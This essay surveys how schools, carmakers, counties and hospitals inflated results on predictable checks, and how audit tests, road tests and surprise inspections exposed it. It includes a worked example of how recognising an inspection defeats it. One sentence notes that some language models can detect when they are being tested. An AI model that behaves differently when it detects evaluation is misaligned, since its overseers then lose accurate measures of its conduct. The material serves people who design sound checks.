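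An experiment would need eight groups to separate the effects of assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, one for each combination. With Gujarat's 473 plants, each group would have had about 59. Some combinations would also make little sense, since central payment achieves little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor. A two-year experiment also doesn't show whether the checks would keep working. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors they were checking.

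## Test scores checked against unfamiliar tests

In Gujarat, engineers repeated the auditors' measurements to find out how far the reports differed from actual pollution levels. Education researchers check exam results in a similar way. When scores rise on a test that has consequences for schools, they check whether scores also rise on an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared for. Pupils who have learned more should do better on both. If they do better only on the first, its scores are inflated.

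An audit test is an imperfect check on scores from the regular test, because pupils who have become good at taking tests in general would do well on both. But it can detect preparation aimed at one particular test, which schools have good reason to provide when the test changes little from year to year.

### One district and two tests

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor American city district that they promised not to name. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and a similar one from 1987, and it published every school's results. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools, where teachers had had no reason to prepare pupils for it since 1986.

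The scores below are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade, which was the national average for pupils tested at that time of year.

| Median school | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The official mathematics results dropped one year and then recovered fully. But on the old test, the pupils of 1990 scored about four months behind the pupils of 1986.

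The new test compared pupils with a more recent national sample, which had set a higher standard, so part of the fall in 1987 had nothing to do with preparation. When Koretz and colleagues scored the old test against a national sample from about the same time as the new test's, the median school's 1990 result dropped from 3.8 to 3.7. The median school also scored 3.7 in 1987, when the new test was still unfamiliar. So these schools did about equally well on two mathematics tests, three years apart, that nobody had prepared for. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but it gives no sign that pupils knew more mathematics after the recovery than before it.

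Some schools had far larger gaps. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on the old mathematics test than on the new one, and one scored more than three years lower. The best school's median on the new test was 8.4, which would put its third-graders at an eighth-grade level. On the old test, no school's median was above 5.1. The new test's scale was stretched at the top, which explains some of the difference, but the highest scores also kept rising from year to year.

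Reading scores fell by eight months when the test changed, but then hardly rose. By 1990 the median school did slightly better on the old test than on the new one, so if teachers had been preparing pupils for the new test, the preparation had not worked. The reading results therefore count against any general rule that schools master a new test within a few years.

### New questions in the same format

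Koretz and colleagues also gave smaller groups of pupils two other tests. One was a parallel form of the district's current test, with different questions in the same format. The other tested the same content in different ways, such as through open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. Because such questions are harder for any pupil, they first used pupils in two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent.

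| Second mathematics test | How it differed from the official test | Result compared with the official test |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel form | New questions, same format | The same |
| The district's old test | Another publisher's multiple-choice test | 16 percentile points lower |
| Alternate test | Same content, different kinds of question | 15 percentile points lower |

Pupils' scores did not drop when they were given new questions in the familiar format, but fell by about 15 percentile points among those given a different, older test. An examination board that writes new questions to the same pattern every year is in effect giving a parallel form, which on this evidence would not remove the inflation. Multiple-choice technique can't explain the whole drop, because the older test was also multiple-choice. Teachers had apparently adapted to finer details of the current test, such as which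 topics it covered or how it worded problems.

Only 136 pupils took the parallel form in mathematics, and they were stronger than average for the district. The result also comes from a single grade there.

### Kentucky and the other American states

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test called KIRIS and rewarded schools whose scores rose. The test relied heavily on open-ended questions, which reformers hoped would be worth teaching to. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Koretz and Barron examined whether the large gains that followed reflected real learning. They compared KIRIS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils, with no consequences for them or their schools.

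Fourth-graders' reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP did not rise. In mathematics, fourth-graders gained 0.61 standard deviations on KIRIS over four years and 0.17 on NAEP, and eighth-graders gained 0.52 and 0.13. Pupils probably learned some mathematics, but only about a quarter of the KIRIS gain carried over to a test their teachers had not prepared them for.

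A gap like this matters only if the score is meant to measure more than performance on that test. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes a panel that advised on using NAEP to check state results after the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that held schools accountable for test scores. The panel concluded that any growth at all on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the two tests differ in format and difficulty. Kentucky's mathematics gains would have met that standard. Koretz and Béguin object that a gain that disappears when the format changes is misleading, because parents and officials want to know about mathematics rather than about one format.

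Gaps have been much smaller in recent years. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) matched 628 two-year changes in state test scores from 2009 to 2024 with NAEP changes for the same state, subject and grade, leaving out 2019 to 2022 because of the pandemic. State scores grew faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. That difference is small, but after 2015 it meant that state scores rose by 0.04 while NAEP scores fell by 0.01. States' gains on their own tests were only moderately correlated with their gains on NAEP, at about 0.5 over the whole period.

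The gap may be inflation, though reardon and colleagues do not call it that. It would also appear if teachers taught their state's curriculum well and NAEP covered somewhat different material.

It is also unsafe to add up 0.05 for every two years since 2009. The researchers had to drop every period in which a state changed its test or its passing standards, more than a third of the total, because scores before and after such a change are not comparable. If scores fall with each new test and climb in between, as mathematics scores did in the 1991 study, their data leave out the falls.

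### The dip after English exam reforms

English examinations give a better idea of how long such a climb lasts. Pupils in England take GCSEs at about 16, and many take AS and A levels at 17 and 18. Exam boards write new questions every year, but the structure of the papers, the pattern of questions and parts of the marking schemes stay much the same until the government reforms the qualification. Performance tends to drop after a reform and then recover. Ofqual, the exam regulator, calls this the sawtooth effect, after the shape it makes on a graph.

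Grades do not show the effect because exam boards adjust for it. Ofqual's *What is the Sawtooth Effect?* explains that the first pupils to take a new exam are not to blame if their teachers are still learning how to prepare them. The boards therefore predict each year's grades from how well the same pupils did in earlier exams, and set the marks needed for each grade accordingly. Paul Newton, Ofqual's research chair, told Tes in *GCSEs 2021* that the adjustment is largest in the first year and smaller in the second. Ofqual assumes that teachers are back to normal by the third year.

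Because the share of pupils who get each grade is roughly fixed in this way, the mark needed for a grade rises when pupils do better on the exam. Ofqual's *An investigation into the 'Sawtooth Effect' in GCSE and AS/A level assessments* (2016) therefore tracked these grade boundaries in more than 1,100 AS and A level units and 450 GCSE units after reforms in 2010 and 2011. On average, the boundaries rose fairly quickly for three years and more slowly after that. Ofqual estimated that the share of pupils reaching a given grade would have grown by about 2% a year at first and 0.5% a year later if the boundaries had not moved. It could not measure the initial drop in performance because the boards had set standards differently before the reforms.

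Grade boundaries would also rise if the questions were getting easier. To check, Ofqual asked examiners in four subjects to rank pupils' exam papers from different years by quality. Most of the rankings broadly matched how the boundaries had moved, so pupils' work did seem to improve.

Older figures fit this timing. After GCSEs replaced the previous exams in 1988, the share of pupils with at least a C in English rose by about 3% a year until 1991. Preparation for the new exam brought no visible gains in the next four years.

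Ofqual concludes that early gains may reflect familiarity with the exam, while later ones are more likely to be real. That seems reasonable, but the study had no audit test, and a recovery in marks does not by itself prove inflation. Ofqual says teachers must get used to both the format and the content of a new exam. As they get better at teaching the content, pupils learn more of the subject, which raises marks just as practice with the format does.

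Lenient examiners can also inflate results. The share of A grades at A level rose every year from 1996 to 2009 without meaningful gains on international tests. Ofqual attributes this kind of rise partly to examiners who, when unsure between two grade boundaries, tended to choose the lower one and then started from it the next year. Changing the questions would not have stopped examiners from lowering the boundaries in this way.

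### How a predictable test inflates scores

Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, analyzed question-by-question results from the mathematics and English tests of three American states. Each state had a long list of standards, or things that pupils should know. Teachers could have predicted which standards would be tested, because a few regularly accounted for a large part of the marks and others never came up. Pupils did better on questions about the standards that had carried more weight in earlier years.

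Teachers probably noticed the pattern and taught to it. But test writers may also prefer the most important standards, which good teachers would emphasize anyway, and the comparison can't fully separate these two explanations.

Koretz and Béguin distinguish two ways in which teaching to a pattern inflates scores. In one, reallocation, teachers move time from topics the test leaves out to topics it includes. Suppose a subject has four equally important topics, pupils have mastered 60% of each, and the test only ever covers the first two. Their teacher now spends more time on those two.

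| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Topic 4 | Test score | Whole subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After | 80% | 80% | 45% | 45% | 80% | 62.5% |

The score rises by 20 points and knowledge of the subject rises by 2.5 points, so 17.5 points of the gain are inflation, even though the pupils do know the first two topics better.

In more formal terms, Koretz and Béguin define the effective test weight of a topic as the amount by which the score changes when performance on that topic improves slightly:

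effective test weight of topic i = ∂(score) / ∂(performance on topic i)

Here the test's weights for the four topics are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, while each topic's importance to the conclusion people draw from the score is 0.25. Teachers who want a higher score have a reason to follow the test's weights, and the more those weights differ from the topics' importance, the more room there is for score inflation.

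Coaching exploits details of a test that don't matter to the subject. One guide to the Massachusetts tenth-grade test pointed out that questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers, and advised pupils to look for triangles with sides in the ratio 3:4:5 or 5:12:13. A pupil who has learned only this can answer the usual question but not one where the two short sides are 2 and 3, so the result overstates what the pupil knows about even that one topic.

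An institution can counter reallocation by varying the topics a test covers, and coaching by varying the style of its questions. Changing only the numbers in last year's questions leaves both the same, but test developers sometimes write such near-copies on purpose to keep scores comparable from year to year.

### Questions planted in a live test

Separate audit tests have drawbacks. NAEP covers only a few grades and doesn't take place every year, and pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. Koretz and Béguin propose planting unfamiliar questions in the test that does count. Some would cover content the test normally leaves out, and others would cover the usual content in an unfamiliar style. If pupils do much better on the ordinary questions than on comparable planted ones, or if the gap grows over the years, scores are probably inflated.

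Unfamiliar style alone can make a test question harder. Koretz and Béguin cite research by Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless (2004) on mathematics questions from the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. Questions that copied another question's content and style were generally easier than those that shared only its mathematical content.

The designers have to decide when to start planting, and each choice has a cost.

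| When planted questions enter | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In the test's first year | Designers can compare the two kinds of question before any coaching begins | Nobody knows yet which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may learn to recognize the planted questions |
| After several years | Designers can study past papers and preparation books and target the patterns in them | Inflation from the first years is hard to measure |
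| At any time, with a trial in a district that doesn't use the test | Designers get a baseline from pupils nobody has coached for it | The trial is expensive, and its pupils may not try |

Starting late causes a problem because states repeat some questions to compare one year with the next. If teachers coach pupils on those questions and the share of correct answers rises from 60% to 70% without any change in knowledge, the state will conclude that pupils have improved. If it then adds a planted question that only half of them can answer, it will judge the question too hard instead of suspecting that the pupils are weaker than they look. A state could start in the first year, and it could also replace the planted questions regularly to make them harder to recognize.

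*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) describes the first three trials, on mathematics tests in three grades where earlier research had found inflation. Many of the comparisons came out as expected, even though the design was likely to understate inflation. The gap between scores on ordinary and planted questions was related to school poverty and to whether a pupil had scored just below the "Proficient" level the year before.

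The result for pupils just below the proficiency line is the most telling, because a school judged by its share of proficient pupils gains most from pushing these pupils over it. The gap therefore followed the schools' incentives. But a number of comparisons found no gap. Pupils may not have been coached in the patterns that those planted questions avoided, or the questions may have been too similar to the ordinary ones, and a null result can't show which.

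Besides detecting inflation, planted questions can give teachers some reason to teach neglected topics, if the questions count towards the score and cover those topics in an unpredictable order.

### Cheating and lack of effort

In the late 1980s John Cannell, an American physician, reported that nearly every state claimed its pupils scored above the national average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps argues that researchers have wrongly dismissed cheating by educators as the cause, and that the evidence for coaching is thin. Phelps sees the main problem as lax security, which lets teachers see the questions in advance or tamper with the answers. Phelps also objects that pupils have little reason to try on audit tests that carry no consequences, and that the 1991 study concealed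 the identities of the district and the tests.

The complaint about secrecy is fair, because outsiders cannot repeat the study. But Koretz and colleagues had little choice. Many districts refused to take part, and one withdrew weeks before testing because it feared political damage if anyone identified it.

They had also anticipated the objection about effort, which was their main reason for including the parallel form. That test had no consequences either, yet pupils did as well on it as on the official one. Practice from taking the official test a few weeks earlier could still have hidden some loss of effort. But the pupils who took the district's old test scored 16 percentile points below their official result in mathematics and only 4 points below it in reading, and boredom should have lowered both.

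Low effort on NAEP would explain a low score in Kentucky but not a flat trend, unless pupils tried less each time, by just enough to cancel what they had learned. The English results avoid this problem because pupils had strong reasons to do well in every year that Ofqual compared.

The results on the parallel form are also evidence against cheating. If teachers had drilled pupils on the actual questions or corrected their answer sheets, scores should have fallen when the researchers brought different questions, but they did not. The researchers had no such check on the 1986 results, so cheating that year could explain part of the later decline on the old test. Cheating also does not easily explain Jennings and Bearak's finding, since a teacher who changes answers has no obvious reason to favor topics that were common in earlier years.

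Phelps may still be right about many of the states in Cannell's survey. The scores are inflated whether the cause is theft or coaching, but the remedy differs. Locking up the test papers would stop theft but wouldn't stop coaching.

Planting questions in a live test answers the objection about effort better than a separate test does, because students who can't tell which questions are planted have the same reason to answer all of them. They may still skip a question that looks strange or long. Koretz and Béguin mention a high-school trial in which most students left the difficult open-ended questions blank.

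### Whether pupils learned anything lasting

An audit test shows whether a gain carries over to different questions given at about the same time. Three randomized studies also measured performance in other subjects or at later dates.

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 primary schools in rural Kenya. For two years, teachers in half of them could win prizes if their school's pupils did well in the district examinations. Pupils who missed the examination were given a low score, so that schools would not gain by keeping weak pupils at home. Pupils in the prize schools did better on the examinations that determined the prizes, but not on other tests, and their advantage disappeared after the program ended. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more examination preparation sessions. The gains came almost entirely from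 preparing for one evaluator's examinations. Differences between schools are unlikely to explain them, because the prize schools were chosen at random.

A larger experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had a much better result. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) offered teachers in 200 randomly chosen rural primary schools bonuses for pupils' gains in mathematics and language, and compared these schools with 100 that had no bonuses. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They did better both on "mechanical" questions, which were like those in the textbook, and on "conceptual" ones, which put the same ideas in an unfamiliar form. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonuses.

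The gains in unrewarded subjects suggest that subjects did not simply compete for teachers' time, as the critics of test-based pay described by Holmstrom and Milgrom feared they would. A child who reads better will probably learn more science too. It may also matter that these pupils had been learning so little that even teaching aimed at the test was an improvement.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, followed students at the US Air Force Academy into later courses. The academy assigns students to professors at random, gives all sections of a course the same exams, and requires everyone to take certain follow-up courses. Some professors' students did unusually well in introductory calculus but then did worse than other students in the more advanced courses. Less experienced introductory professors tended to produce better results in the first course but worse results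 in the later ones. Students gave higher ratings to professors who raised their grades in the course being taught.

One explanation is that some professors taught what the examination would cover while others gave students a deeper understanding. Carrell and West could not observe this directly. Students who struggled in the first course may also have developed better study habits, which would have helped them later even if they had understood less. In either case, an academy that promoted professors based on their students' first-year results would often have chosen the wrong people.

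Unseen questions have accompanied both real learning and preparation for the next test, and what else was unfamiliar about the test seems to matter. In the 1991 study, where only the questions changed, pupils kept their inflated scores. In Andhra Pradesh, where teachers knew that some questions would take an unfamiliar form, drilling textbook exercises was a less reliable way to earn a bonus, and pupils learned things that carried over. But the Indian and Kenyan experiments also calculated rewards differently, and neither varied the test. To isolate the effect of unpredictability, researchers would have to pay every teacher by the same rule, randomly give some schools a predictable test and others an unpredictable one, and compare the pupils on a third test that none of the teachers had seen.

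## Car, air-quality and hospital checks that can be foreseen

Cars, factories and hospitals operate all year, but regulators check them only occasionally. If the people who run them know when a check is happening, as pupils do with an examination, they may be able to meet the standard during the check and ignore it the rest of the time.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Regulators in the United States and Europe test new car models in a laboratory before they go on sale. The wheels turn on rollers while the car follows a prescribed pattern of speeds. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues explain that the pattern is standardized and public so that an independent party can run the test openly and fairly.

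Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the published test patterns. Software in the engine's control unit compared the distance the car had traveled over time with those patterns. If the drive matched none of them, the software weakened some of the controls on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants.

The cars could meet the limits, but doing so all the time was expensive because some of the controls use extra fuel or produce more soot, which clogs the particle filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, cited by Contag and colleagues, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, while the rules required 120,000.

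Contag and colleagues examined about 900 versions of the control software and found a likely cheating device in 406 of them. At the end of 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating, a few versions for the Passat also began to check the angle of the steering wheel. The researchers found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X. It didn't need to recognize a test, because a timer kept the emission controls fully on for about as long as a test lasts and then relaxed them.

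A laboratory test was very unlikely to reveal either device. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, describes tests of three diesel cars driven on Californian roads with portable instruments. Over five routes, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. In the laboratory, both had emitted about half the limit or less. The road drives began with warm engines, which should if anything have reduced NOx, since cold starts usually raise it.

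Both of these cars were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed. The third car met the limit on most routes, so a diesel could comply in ordinary traffic. But it too emitted about ten times the limit on a hilly rural route, so a gap between laboratory and road emissions does not by itself prove cheating.

The proof came in the investigation that followed, when Volkswagen admitted using the devices after state and federal officials demanded an explanation. This is reported in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by California's air regulator, CARB. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a formal notice on 18 September 2015. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* states that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, and that the agency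 added screening for such devices to its checks a week after the notice.

### On-road tests in Europe

The British, German and French governments then tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to a University of Michigan article. The manufacturers mostly argued that legal exemptions covered them.

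ICCT (2016) points out that, until 2017, carmakers in the European Union had to show only in the laboratory that they met emissions limits. Since then, new models have also had to pass a road test with portable instruments on board.

Roadside sensors provide a good independent measure of what on-road testing achieved. They analyze the exhaust of each passing car in less than a second, so the car's software has no test pattern to recognize. Wilson, Farren and colleagues (2023), in *The impact on passenger car emissions associated with the promotion and demise*, used more than 600,000 such measurements from 77 British sites and concluded that on-road testing greatly sped up the fitting of effective NOx controls. They estimate that the growth of diesel in Britain added 721,000 tonnes of NOx over three decades. The move away from diesel after the scandal saved only 41,000 tonnes, because new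 diesel cars had become so much cleaner.

The road test may not deserve all the credit, because the scandal also put pressure on carmakers and the limits became stricter. But stricter limits alone had not worked before. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) notes that NOx from new diesel cars rose for a long time while the limits fell. It credits the road test with finally bringing emissions into line with the limits, at levels close to those of gasoline cars. In roadside measurements in Edinburgh and Glasgow, however, most of the diesel cars built after the test came in still emitted more than their limit, although average NOx emissions fell by about 60% with the first standard that included a road test.

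The road test also has limits. Concawe, a research body of the European oil industry, warns that very high speeds, slow congested traffic and low temperatures may still be a challenge for cars that pass. A manufacturer that knows which conditions the test covers can concentrate on those. Contag and colleagues add that a control unit could in principle use any of its sensors, such as those for temperature and air pressure, to identify a test.

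Lawmakers and courts were still dealing with the consequences a decade later. The EU adopted its next emission standard, Euro 7, in 2024, to apply to new car models from late November 2026. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. That October the High Court in London began hearing claims by British owners against five other carmakers, which denied using illegal devices.

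### Air monitors that ran one day in six

Volkswagen needed software to recognize an emissions test, but American counties could look up the days on which their air would be tested. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA judges whether each county's air contains too many fine particles. If it does, factories there face stricter permits, and the local government can lose federal highway money. Many monitors collect particles on filters that staff change by hand and send to a laboratory. The EPA's 1993 estimates put the cost of a site at about $41,000 a year if it ran every day and $21,000 if it ran every sixth day. Hundreds of sites therefore followed the six-day schedule, which the EPA published before the start of each year.

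Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013. A satellite that passed over at about 10:30 every morning measured how much airborne particles dimmed the sunlight, whether or not the ground monitor was running.

| Monitoring site | How much dirtier the air was on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| One day in six | 1.6% |
| One day in six, after a month above the annual limit | Over 7% |
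| One day in three | Under 0.3%, which could be chance |
| Every day, compared on the six-day calendar | No detectable difference |
| One day in six, after the monitor had closed | No detectable difference |
| Pollutants with no legal limit, mostly one day in six | No detectable difference |

The last three rows make an innocent explanation unlikely. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, and if something else did, the gap should have appeared at these sites too. When monitors closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had therefore been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to other days.

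A gap of 7% could decide whether a county passes. Suppose the air contains 15.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter on unmonitored days and 7% less, or 14.4, on monitored ones. The true average is (5 × 15.5 + 14.4)/6 = 15.3, which is above the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time. But the monitor records 14.4, so the county passes. The satellite measures the whole column of air above a site, so the gap at ground level may be larger or smaller than 7%.

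Individual factories rarely know last month's readings, and one factory has little effect on a county's average. Zou therefore looked for signs that local governments were involved. Many of them issue warnings on days of bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. These warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. The increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, too few to account for the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which usually have spare capacity and can shift production by a day more easily than coal plants.

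Zou doubts that the obvious remedy, a random schedule, would be simple. Staff need notice to prepare the filters and laboratory work, and if the local government knows the dates, polluters may learn them too. Local officials can also affect which days count. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when the local government forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 American monitors, they found groups with this suspicious pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

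### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2001 the British government began giving English hospitals and ambulance services yearly star ratings. The ratings depended on about 50 kinds of targets, but a few, mostly on waiting times, mattered most. Managers who did badly faced public shaming and possibly dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined what followed.

Reported waits fell sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Before the ratings, the slowest ambulance services had reached about 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. After this became a key target, the slowest reached nearly 70%. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was recorded as waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland,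 which had no such ratings, the shares of waiting patients were 10%, 16% and 22%.

Some of this was gaming. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and in the altered records a suspicious number of journeys took just under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure they could see them within four hours of entering. Others put wheeled stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Doctors also reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and canceled operations to look better during the period when the government measured emergency waits.

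Both parts of Campbell's law applied here. The altered ambulance times corrupted the indicator, and the pressure to meet targets distorted patients' care. A large hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, because no one systematically audited the data. Patient surveys give a partial answer. In 2002/03, 69% of emergency patients said they had spent less than four hours in the department. Two years later 77% said so, so patients' experience did improve, but the official figure was 96%. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but such mistakes would have to be very common to explain the 19-point gap.

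Bevan and Hood also worry that gaming spreads. An honest manager who reports a missed target may be punished while a neighbor who adjusts the figures is praised, which gives honest managers a reason to adjust theirs. Publishing every target and measurement rule in advance makes gaming easier. Bevan and Hood propose that the government explain how it will choose what to measure but reveal the choice only afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are working or what speed will set them off.

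The proposal might lose some of the targets' benefits. Waits fell because managers knew exactly which figures could get them fired. Under the proposal, as with Lazear's hidden examination topics, hospitals might have neglected follow-up appointments less but also cut the longest waits more slowly. Bevan and Hood don't discuss this trade-off, though they acknowledge that uncertainty would reduce gaming without ending it.

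They also recommend random visits. Inspectors who go to a hospital can talk to its staff, and researchers studying nursing homes in the United States and Australia found that an employee gave a useful tip during almost every inspection.

### Fewer deaths during inspection weeks

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, sends inspectors unannounced every 18 to 36 months, and they stay for about a week. A hospital that loses its accreditation may have to close. Although the visits are unannounced, The Incidental Economist's *AcademyHealth* points out that employees know when one is under way and that hospitals often train them in "survey readiness".

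Harvard researchers led by Michael Barnett studied 1.7 million admissions of Medicare patients, most of them elderly, to 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Of the patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers found a gap of 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions during inspection weeks. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.22 points, but when the researchers replaced the inspection dates with random ones 1,000 times, they almost never got such a large drop.

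The effect was greatest at major teaching hospitals, where the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. Patients in the two groups were similar and had similar procedures, and hospitals did not admit fewer people during inspections. The hospitals therefore seem to have been able to keep more patients alive than they normally did. An accreditation visit may accurately measure the quality of care that week but overestimate it for the rest of the year.

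Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Rates of a common hospital infection and several measures of patient safety did not change noticeably, although inspectors look for such things. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers suggest that closer attention and fewer interruptions may have improved doctors' decisions. Barnett compares the effect to traffic slowing near a police officer.

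Healthcare Dive reports that there could be 3,600 fewer deaths if large teaching hospitals were this vigilant all year. This assumes that staff can sustain the extra effort. They may get through an inspection week by postponing meetings, paperwork and training, which they can't postpone forever. The Joint Commission nevertheless urged hospitals to find out what they do differently in those weeks and keep doing it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*.

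Unannounced inspections keep hospitals from preparing for a known date, though hospitals can still make changes after the inspectors arrive. In data from 1995 to 1997, when hospitals still knew the date, they complied better with standards as a visit approached, and the improvement began to fade after the inspection ended, according to a summary on the Joint Commission's website.

### Recognizing a check

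Varying the conditions of a check works to the extent that the party being examined can't tell the check from ordinary operation. Even imperfect recognition makes checks much less effective. Suppose an inspector visits a factory on one day in 100, running cleanly costs the factory 1 a day, and the fine for being caught running dirty is 200. If the factory can't tell which days are inspection days, the expected fine for running dirty is 200 × 1/100 = 2 a day, so it runs cleanly all the time.

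Now suppose the manager watches for a warning sign, such as an unfamiliar car at the gate, that appears on 90% of inspection days and 5% of other days.

chance of an inspection if the sign appears = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15%

chance of an inspection if it doesn't = (0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.1%

The expected fine for running dirty is now about 31 on days with the sign and 0.2 on days without it, so the factory runs cleanly only when the sign appears. The inspector finds it clean on 90% of visits, but it is clean on just 5% of other days. The fine would have to be more than 940 to keep the factory clean every day, whereas a fine above 100 would be enough without the warning sign.

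A surprise check's value also depends on whether the people or companies being checked recognize it in time to respond. A restaurant can't install a refrigerator after the inspector arrives, so a surprise visit is a fair test of its equipment. Doctors can pay closer attention within minutes, and Volkswagen's software could change how the engine ran during a drive. Surprise checks therefore work least well on behavior that is quick to change and hard to keep up.

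Regulators can make checks look like ordinary operation. The actors who visited Dutch family doctors as patients did this successfully, and roadside sensors do it for cars. Designers of language-model tests face the same problem, because some models can detect signs that they are being tested. A regulator can also check all the time, as the daily air monitors did, so that recognizing a check gives no advantage, but this costs more.

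With software, an inspector can read the code instead of watching the behavior. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that did this for Volkswagen's control software in less than two minutes per version on average, at least 100 times faster than a laboratory test. But the program searched for code that compared the car's driving with a pattern, so it was not designed to catch a simple timer like Fiat's.

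## The measurable skill of working out what evaluators want

Volkswagen's software only had to detect that it was being tested, but job applicants have to guess what interviewers are rating, because employers seldom tell them. Some applicants guess much better than others, and personnel psychologists have been measuring this skill, which they call the ability to identify criteria (ATIC), since the early 1990s. *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work* (Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues, 2011) defines it as correctly perceiving the performance criteria while taking part in an evaluation.

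ATIC is the closest thing to a direct measure of a general skill at reading evaluators, but it covers only half of that skill, because a candidate who works out what an interviewer wants must still be able to supply it.

### Scoring the guesses

Most of this research uses structured interviews, where every candidate gets the same questions, or assessment centers, where candidates act out work situations such as a group discussion or a meeting with an angry client. Each question or exercise is meant to measure particular qualities, called dimensions. One question in *Why do Situational Interviews Predict Job Performance?* (Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues, 2014) describes returning from vacation to a stack of letters, more than 100 unread emails, several client meetings and an urgent request from the boss. The interviewers used it to rate how well candidates organize their work.

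After the interview, candidates see the questions again and write down what they think each one measured, with examples of relevant behavior. Trained raters score how well each guess matches the intended dimension, from 0 for no match to 3 for a complete match. If a candidate makes several guesses for a question, only the best one counts. The ATIC score is the average over all questions, so a candidate who gets 3, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0 on six questions scores 1.5, which is about average for Ingold and colleagues' candidates.

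Counting only the best guess could reward people who list everything they can think of. But *The Effect of a Dilemma on the Relationship Between Ability to Identify* (Latham and Itzchakov, 2021) reports that a 2012 analysis by Melchers and others found candidates did better in interviews when their ideas were more accurate, not when they had more of them. A remaining weakness is that candidates write their guesses afterwards, so some may have worked out the dimension only in hindsight.

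### Better guesses and higher ratings

In *I know what you want to know*, Melchers, Klehe and colleagues (2009) put 92 students and recent graduates through a simulated interview for a management trainee position. Its 24 questions measured planning, cooperation and leadership. Independent raters judged that the average candidate fully identified what 11 of the questions measured, but individuals ranged from 2 to 19.

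Candidates' ability to identify criteria (ATIC) had a correlation of 0.26 with their interview scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.36 when candidates matched their own written guesses to a list of dimensions. The tenth of candidates who guessed best scored about one standard deviation higher in the interview than the tenth who guessed worst, though each group had only about nine people.

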